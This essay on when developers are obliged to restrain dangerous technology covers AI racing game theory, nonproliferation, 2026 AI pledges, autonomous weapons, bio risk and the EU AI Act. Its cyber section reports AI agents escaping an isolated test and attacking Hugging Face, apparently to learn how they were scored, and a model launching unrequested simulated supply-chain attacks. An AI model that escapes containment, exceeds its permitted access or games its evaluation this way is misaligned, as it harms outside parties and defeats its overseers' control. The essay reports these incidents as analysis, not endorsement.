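People can be wrong for years about whether a rival will build something. Joseph Rotblat began research on the atom bomb because he thought Germany might make one. Miller (2005) quotes his later explanation that having a bomb too, and threatening to retaliate with it, seemed the only way to stop Germany from using one. Rotblat never meant anyone to drop it, even on Germany.

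Germany had largely given up on a bomb in 1942, well before Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Americans designed theirs. He soon suspected that his work there was unjustified, but he carried on because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut" (quoted in the biographical article *Joseph Rotblat*). Towards the end of 1944 he learned that the German project was over, and he resigned. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Some of his colleagues stayed to finish what they had started, and others because they hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan.

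By then the project also had a new rival, the Soviet Union. *Rotblat Account* describes Rotblat's "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If people can justify continuing by naming a new rival each time, they never have to stop. Anyone who relies on this argument should say which rival they mean and what evidence would show that it had stopped competing.

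The claim that others will build a technology anyway is more plausible when the technology is easy to copy. Hagendorff notes that few people have the skill and resources to reproduce a difficult machine learning system, although ready-made tools keep lowering the skill required. Few companies can train frontier AI, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading American developers' models are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If one of these developers stopped, the others would probably reach the same capabilities within about a year.

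However, each company's competitors make the same argument about it. If they all keep building because they expect the others to, the forecast comes true only because they all believe it.

### What restraint can still prevent

Even if a rival eventually builds the technology, restraint can delay it, and people can use the extra time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that another year or two before AI models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers used it to make the models behave as intended. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

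Restraint can also slow rivals, since a company chasing the leader has less reason to hurry if the leader slows down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes the converse, that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Amodei also claims that good conduct spreads. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He is praising his own company's strategy, but there is also public evidence for it. In September 2026 he promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

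Restraint achieves little when the person holding back is easy to replace. Rotblat's resignation from the Manhattan Project did not noticeably delay the bomb, which the Americans tested seven months later. A leading AI company has far more influence over its field than one physicist had over a project with thousands of staff, so it is less justified in claiming that its restraint would change nothing.

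### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a case in which restraint would prevent no harm in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him one at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will do the research with more zeal.

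On an outcome-based view, it seems George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams objected that this view makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions, and that George would have to weigh his deepest convictions against a salary like any other consideration.

A consequentialist can reply that George's clear conscience does nothing for the weapons' future victims. If the forecast about the keener chemist is right, refusing leaves them in more danger. This reply is strong, but it does not make accepting the job right in general. Enough refusals by reluctant chemists would slow the laboratory's work, while it would never lack staff if they all accepted.

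The reply also works only if George does the research more slowly or more carefully than his rival would have. Similarly, a company that joins a race because it expects to be more careful than the others weakens that excuse once it competes to be first. The blogger Zvi makes this complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the company encourages others both to improve their safety practices and to race towards superintelligence.

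Failing to restrain oneself can be wrong even when one's restraint alone would prevent no harm. If two factories on a river each dump enough poison to kill all the fish, neither owner can save any by stopping alone. A rule that requires restraint only when it prevents harm would imply that neither owner has done anything wrong, even though together they have killed every fish. At the very least, the owners ought to try to stop together.

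Some duties hold regardless of what rivals do. An army may not torture prisoners just because its enemy does, and Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought the same about threatening to destroy cities. But rivals' conduct does matter to many restrictions on technology. A company that delays a useful product gives up something of value, and it can reasonably ask whether the delay will do any good if its rivals go ahead.

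### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies are developing the same technology, and each must decide whether to race or restrain itself without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers mean a better outcome for that company.

| What the companies do | Payoffs with no accident cost | Payoffs with a shared accident cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 each | 3 each |
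| One races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

Without a deduction for accidents, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. A company that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI industry.

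The last column subtracts 2 from both companies whenever either of them races, to represent an accident that would hurt them both. If one company holds back, the other now does best by holding back too, because it gets 3 rather than 2. But if one races, the other still does best by racing. Holding back alone would give it −1 rather than 0, because it would be harmed by the accident anyway and also lose the race.

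Once the accident cost is included, a company should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. More generally, let c be the accident cost and p the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint gains c − 1 if the rival also holds back and loses 1 if the rival races, so on average it gains pc − 1 and is the better choice whenever p is greater than 1/c. The required probability therefore falls as the accident cost rises. If the cost were 10, a company would need only a little more than a 10 per cent chance that its rival would hold back.

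These numbers are for a case where a second racer adds no danger. If the expected harm from an accident rose from 2 to 3.5 when both companies raced, each would get −1.5. A company whose rival was racing would then do better to hold back and get −1. So a company whose own work makes an accident much more likely can't justify racing just because another company has started.

The payoffs also include only the companies' gains and losses. The companies may still be in the prisoner's dilemma if bystanders would suffer most of the damage. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would give them more reason to hold back. Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability alongside new regulation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

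### Why the duty includes verification

When an accident would do enough harm, both companies prefer mutual restraint, and only their doubt about each other prevents it. A company that could easily remove the doubt and doesn't is partly to blame for the race. Its duty therefore includes giving rivals good reason to believe it will hold back (assurance) and letting somebody check (verification).

A company that promises to stop if its rivals do has to state its conditions precisely enough for the rivals to know when they have met them. Otherwise, two companies could each promise to stop if the other did, race for years, and truthfully say that they had kept their word. The company's promise is also worth little unless it tries to bring those conditions about.

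Verification alone would not end a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would still gain by racing against a rival that it knew was holding back. The companies would also need penalties for racing. Verification is easier for some technologies than for others. Seismometers on another continent can detect an underground nuclear explosion, but rivals can't easily tell from outside whether a company has started to train a new model.

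A rival's conduct may excuse a company from a long pause without excusing it from every other measure. The company can still take precautions that require little time or money, open itself to inspection and propose an agreement. If it is three months ahead, it can also delay for six weeks without losing its lead.

### Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a reciprocal promise of this kind. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. In Article VI, all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for forgoing them, and Article VI was part of what they got.

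Only one side of this bargain is easy to check. IAEA inspectors monitor nuclear material in the countries that renounced nuclear weapons, but no inspector judges whether the nuclear states are negotiating in good faith. The article also sets no deadline and requires no specific number of reductions. A nuclear state can therefore claim for decades to be keeping its promise, despite the International Court of Justice's unanimous view that the negotiations must reach a conclusion.

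The nuclear states' slow progress gives other members a serious complaint, since nobody should have to keep one side of a bargain indefinitely while the other side ignores it. But it doesn't release them from their own promise, because they owe it to their neighbours as well as to the nuclear powers. A country that responded by building a bomb would mainly endanger those neighbours, most of which have kept their promises. Many non-nuclear states chose a better response in 2017, when they adopted the treaty prohibiting the weapons.

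### What AI companies promised in 2026

AI developers now talk about their rivals in much the same way. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, says that every leading developer, including his own company, is under pressure to make money and stay at the research frontier, faces geopolitical pressure, and is prone to pride and ambition. He says these incentives can conflict with "doing the right thing" and asks critics outside the companies to speak up. Leo XIV calls the same rivalry an "armed" competition. Such pressures can explain why a company fails to restrict its technology, but they don't excuse the failure, just as a sales bonus doesn't excuse a salesman for lying.

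In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Lawfare quotes a leading company saying it would expect to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's June pledge as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. That criticism would be fair if Anthropic had only waited for its rivals, but it has since asked for laws that would bind them too.

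Employees made a similar appeal in late July. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatories to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories don't commit anybody to slow down, but they ask for the means of verification that two wary developers would need before doing so.

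One of the signatories, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate. They thought coordinated efforts to set the pace were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

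Other measures did not depend on rivals. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its own training after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Amodei's September essay combined both kinds of measure in a three-step plan. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever anyone else did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

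| Measure | Does it depend on rivals? | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause after the July breach | No | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic's June pledge | Yes, others must verifiably slow down too | Nobody has had to check it yet |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | The evaluators, within the access they get |
| White House accord, September | No | Outside auditors, with no common test |
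| Anthropic's training delay, November | No | Mainly Anthropic |

Of these measures, outside evaluators are the most useful for reassuring rivals, because they could confirm the rest. Zvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees, since the companies also have trade secrets to protect. That concern is reasonable, but evaluators can't reassure a rival about important work they aren't able to see.

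President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls within each company, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Companies that follow it may have fewer accidents, but none of the four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

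### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay let the company move more staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

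Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He fears that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help, and a wait gives people time to study each new model first. The difference between the two waits may roughly indicate how much longer Anthropic thinks it could wait if its rivals had to wait too.

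The delay is an exception to the claim that no company can slow down by itself, but outsiders can hardly verify that it happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its November share sale. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the blog's author believes Anthropic did postpone something.

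Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The six weeks did not visibly slow the others, since Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. But those releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they don't show how rivals will respond to it.

Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first argument depends on rivals, so Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined. The question is a good test of anyone who blames competition, because a person who would refuse even a universal pause can't use rivals as an excuse and must defend the technology on its merits.

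### Agreements between competitors

An agreement could take several forms. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers of frontier AI, sets out four:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
- They hire the same auditor, and all pause if any developer's model fails its tests.
- The law requires them to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

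The shared auditor would give each company some evidence about its rivals' conduct, though a company could still leave the arrangement. A legal requirement would also bind companies that never wanted to agree.

Competition law is an obstacle to voluntary agreements between rivals. Governments normally forbid competitors to agree on how much to produce or when to release it, because such agreements leave customers with worse products or higher prices. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of prosecution may discourage even safety work that clearly benefits the public. He suggests adapting American policy to allow such cooperation without giving up the law's basic principles. A narrow exemption would make sense if the government supervised it, since companies could otherwise describe an ordinary cartel as a safety agreement.

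### Who gains from a restriction, and who decides

Restrictions can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that large developers can afford many lawyers, and that regulation aimed at them would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Some Chinese critics make the same objection about countries. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies".

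This worry is reasonable, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons. A fairer restriction would put the heaviest burden on whoever is ahead. For example, making companies wait before they use a new frontier model to build the next one could slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. An expensive licence for anyone entering the field would have the opposite effect. Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare a small start-up, but they could still burden a challenger just as it caught up with the leaders.

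Another objection is that a government strong enough to enforce a restriction may become dangerous itself. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explores this problem. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear explosion at home with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A legal ban alone would fail, because among billions of people a few would do it anyway.

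Bostrom argued that surviving such a discovery might require extremely effective policing of individuals, along with a global authority able to restrain states. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device that continuously records what they do. He did not recommend such a system now, and he acknowledged that it could make tyranny easier.

Enforcement needs more power when more people could break the rule. As long as training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch a few dozen buildings and leave everyone else alone. If the same capabilities later ran on a home computer, enforcement might require the kind of surveillance that Bostrom described. People who fear a powerful state therefore have a reason to support modest restrictions early, before severe ones become the only kind that would work.

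Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it off. Amodei's proposal does include some limits on those officials. They could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk, but they would have to follow clear procedures. Federal law would set minimum standards, and in most areas states could go further, so no single agency would make every decision.

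The power to stop a model is less dangerous than the power to take it over, and a law can grant the first without the second. Officials should have to publish their reasons, and companies should be able to appeal to a court. These protections can fail, but leaving companies unregulated concentrates power too. Wagman (2026) quotes Amodei's view that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and reports that Amodei doesn't think AI leaders should decide the technology's future.

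The people who would suffer from an accident have a better claim to decide on restrictions than those who profit from the race. Citizens' panels can represent some of them, as one did when it reviewed DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the 1970s. National governments have a wider mandate, but they may be competitors themselves. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". That reasoning makes his government a poor judge of whether American companies should slow down.

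A national regulator also has no mandate from people in other countries, who might suffer as much from an accident. An international inspectorate could represent them better, but governments would have to create it and give it access. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It would help them react to an accident, but neither could use it to check whether the other was restraining its AI development.

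## Which uses of AI meet the criteria

Anyone who restricts AI has to decide which uses to cover. AI can choose a target for a missile, break into a computer, help someone make a virus or flag a family's benefit claim as fraud, and a measure that suits one use may be useless or far too harsh for another. For each use, people need to know how it is destructive, whether something that should trigger a restriction has happened, how good the evidence is, what the mildest effective measure is, and what they would lose under it.

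### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon attacks without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones aren't autonomous weapons, because a remote operator makes those choices. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

Autonomous weapons are destructive by design, and engineers have shown that they can build them, so they meet a criterion based on capability. Evidence of actual harm is patchier. Activists say that forces in some conflict zones have already deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). But PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that neither the UN nor the Red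 Cross had confirmed any use in battle. An outsider who examines a wrecked drone usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose its target.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) argues that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war. It considers a weapon that kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander could not have foreseen this one, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. However, a commander who releases a weapon he can't predict has already acted recklessly, and a court could convict him for that. The argument therefore supports strict rules about command and record-keeping more directly than it supports a ban.

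Another argument is about dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, raised the concern in 2013 that letting machines decide whom to kill might be wrong however accurate they became. Leo XIV's point about conscience is similar. A machine that hunts for people may kill a man whom no person ever thought about. An artillery shell doesn't consider anyone's life either, but somebody chose to fire it at that place and time. The dignity argument counts against weapons that target people and hardly at all against one that shoots down missiles.

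The danger to civilians is, in principle, easier to measure. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments that the law of war requires, such as whether an attack would harm too many civilians. It also fears that armed groups and criminals will obtain weapons that target people.

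Defenders reply that autonomous weapons might spare lives. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would not. Russia's delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

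If that were true, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, but the delegate gave no figures. An army could also get much of the benefit by fitting the same sensors to a weapon that waits for a person's approval, in which case the autonomy itself would fail the test of necessity. But waiting isn't always possible. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why armies want machines that act alone: the enemy may jam the radio link, the attack may come too fast, or there may be too many machines for the available operators. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile would lose a great deal under a total ban.

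### Why control depends on the setting

Campaigners often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but examining a weapon alone cannot establish whether it is under control. The chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues compares three naval examples. A guided torpedo carries out a decision a person made when launching it. A smart mine waits for a ship with a certain sound, so the person who laid it chose a kind of target but no particular ship. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more room to interpret its orders. No sharp line separates a machine that carries out a human decision from one that makes its own.

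Where a weapon is used can matter even more than how it is designed. Suppose a drone that attacks armoured vehicles mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a target. Over a desert battlefield with 50 enemy vehicles and ten civilian ones, it would have about a one in ten chance of attacking any civilian vehicle. Over the main road out of a city, with 50 enemy vehicles and 5,000 civilian ones, it would attack about 50 civilian vehicles. Only the first use could plausibly be lawful.

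A commander can exercise control in advance, by choosing where and when to send a weapon, or during the attack, by stepping in. Deciding in advance leaves time to think but relies on information that may be out of date when the weapon arrives. Stepping in uses current information but may leave only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many decisions as possible beforehand and keeping the ability to change them. They also warn against giving a person a decision without the time or information to make it, since that person would be blamed for a badly designed system they never controlled.

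Diplomats have begun to write rules of this kind. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts, is a draft that states later amended. It recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the length of an operation and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. It also recommended that commanders be able to switch weapons off in time, and that no weapon significantly change its own mission, for example by learning during an operation. Limits on area and target would prohibit using the imaginary drone on the city road but allow it in the desert.

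Most of the limits in the draft were worded as things states "should" do, and many of its firm prohibitions repeated existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Governments also disagree about how much human control is required. Turkey told the expert group that references to human control should not require constant, direct control at every phase, according to a UN transcript. That position is reasonable for a torpedo on its way to a warship but less so for a weapon that spends hours searching a town.

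### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose protocols include the ban on blinding lasers. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called for a binding agreement. In a joint appeal published by the ICRC, they said that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", namely machines targeting humans autonomously. They added that some of the engineers who develop these systems had themselves warned about them.

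News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

On 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties to the convention had accepted them. Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the draft for combining prohibitions with regulations. But Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

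According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Without that requirement, a government could claim that a commander exercised human judgement merely by switching the weapon on.

The review conference in Geneva began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, but Izumi Nakamitsu,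 the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. Activists blamed Washington as well as Moscow, but diplomats told The Guardian, according to RBC-Ukraine, that the Russians had dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Ukraine were among the countries that supported, or were ready to support, a new protocol.

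The outcome is weak evidence about whether a ban is justified. Any of the 128 parties can block a decision under the consensus rule, and several of those that objected are developing the weapons. The same rule did not prevent the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but armies then had little to give up. The two-year delay could make a ban harder to achieve, because by 2028 more armies will have bought the weapons and trained their troops to rely on them.

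States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did with the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but the countries that did have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to support a call for negotiations, though such a vote commits a government to much less than a treaty does.

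The criteria support a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets. These weapons have a destructive purpose, the capability exists, and the argument from dignity doesn't depend on uncertain statistics about accuracy. Under a ban, an army's drones could not attack soldiers on their own after the enemy jammed the radio link, but that loss seems bearable. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want such drones, yet RBC-Ukraine reports that manufacturers there expect people to keep making the decision to strike. Limits on place, time and target are enough for a gun that defends a ship against missiles.

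### Cyber operations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it, and they seem to have acted mainly to find out how the test scored them.

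According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably caused it. The incident was a clear case of lost control, demonstrated the agents' capability, and harmed an outside company, so it met three of the possible triggers for restriction.

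OpenAI's own rating supports the same conclusion. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserves the "Critical" level in cyber security for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It released the model two days later but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A developer has commercial reasons to exaggerate its product's power or play down its dangers, so the rating would be weaker evidence if nobody else had tested the model.

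The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people would install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs.

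The attacks took place entirely in a simulation, and the figure is a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour with the filters on. But it does show what the filters have to contain. It also shows a weakness in limits on access, because vetting customers does little to prevent an attack that no customer requested, such as one that an honest security researcher could set off by accident.

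Misuse and loss of control therefore call for different measures. Limited access suits misuse because it keeps the full capability from criminals. It would have made no difference in July, when the agents were working for OpenAI itself. The proper response to loss of control is to pause tests of this kind until somebody, preferably from outside the company, has shown that the agents can't get out.

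A ban on all AI models with cyber skills would fail the proportionality test, because defenders need the same skills. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the Firefox browser and found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, classed 14 of them as highly serious. It then fixed most of the flaws for its hundreds of millions of users. An attacker who found those flaws first could have used them against the same people.

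### Biological and chemical weapons

No public evidence appears to connect a frontier model with a successful biological or chemical attack, so any duty to restrict these models has to rest on their capabilities or on an estimate of the risk. The evidence about both is hard to interpret.

The best experiment so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

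This result is reassuring about the models and people in the trial. Earlier tests had mostly used written questions, which a model can answer well without being much help to someone doing lab work. Many people who had worried about the scores on those tests should probably have worried somewhat less about novices.

But because only nine people succeeded, the trial could have missed a real difference. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from 5 to 7 per cent, a trial would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

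The trial also doesn't rule out an effect from later models, because the systems its participants used were more than a year old by late 2026. It didn't test trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that most of the novices failed to master and might gain more from good advice, and it didn't cover chemistry.

Anthropic's findings of June 2026 concern a newer model and more capable users. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These findings are consistent with each other and with the trial, because a model may be of little use to a beginner, speed up a well-funded team, and still not help that team invent something new.

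Thresholds are less reassuring, because a company could truthfully report that a model was below the threshold even though the danger from it had grown considerably. Anthropic also assessed its own model against the threshold, as it did under its earlier safety policy.

The uncertainty doesn't matter much when a measure imposes little burden. A filter that blocks detailed help with making weapons doesn't affect most users, so even a small probability of preventing an epidemic justifies it. It hinders researchers who study dangerous diseases when it blocks their ordinary questions, but giving them access after checking their identity and workplace would solve most of that problem. Müller similarly recommended confining dangerous information in general to a select few. A ban on all biological uses would need far better evidence, because it would also stop work on vaccines and cancer drugs.

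### Decisions that exclude people

Software that sorts applications for jobs, loans or benefits can harm people in ordinary use, as leaded petrol did. The evidence of this harm comes from people who have already suffered it rather than from forecasts.

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a program that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. Officials examined the high-scoring applications by hand, but the program did not show them the reason for the score. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money back, often in amounts large enough to ruin them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75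 million euros for its use of nationality data.

The software did not cause all of this. For years officials applied the law so harshly that parents who couldn't document a small part of their costs had to repay the whole benefit. Many families would still have suffered if the authority had scrapped the software and kept that practice. But the software helped determine which families officials checked, and nationality was one of the factors it used.

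The case also shows that a human decision-maker may be poor protection. An official who knows only that a computer flagged a family as suspicious can't correct a mistake. She needs the reasons for the score and enough time to check them, much as an officer does before approving a strike.

The European Union's AI Act bans a few practices and regulates many more. Since February 2025 it has prohibited eight:

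- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- social scoring, meaning that someone rates people on their behaviour or character and others treat them unfairly as a result
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from a profile or personality alone
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures
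- reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using physical features to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation
- real-time identification of people in public places by the police, with exceptions

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment adds AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

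The list prohibits purposes and effects rather than kinds of software, as the general-purpose criterion does for chlorine. A shop normally may not use software to read its employees' emotions, but this ban doesn't stop it from reading its customers'. One example of social scoring in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines is a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts such as a spouse's nationality. An agency that used only the income and childcare hours on the form would normally fall under the milder rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules require testing, records and human oversight, and also cover most software that ranks job applicants or estimates whether someone can repay a loan.

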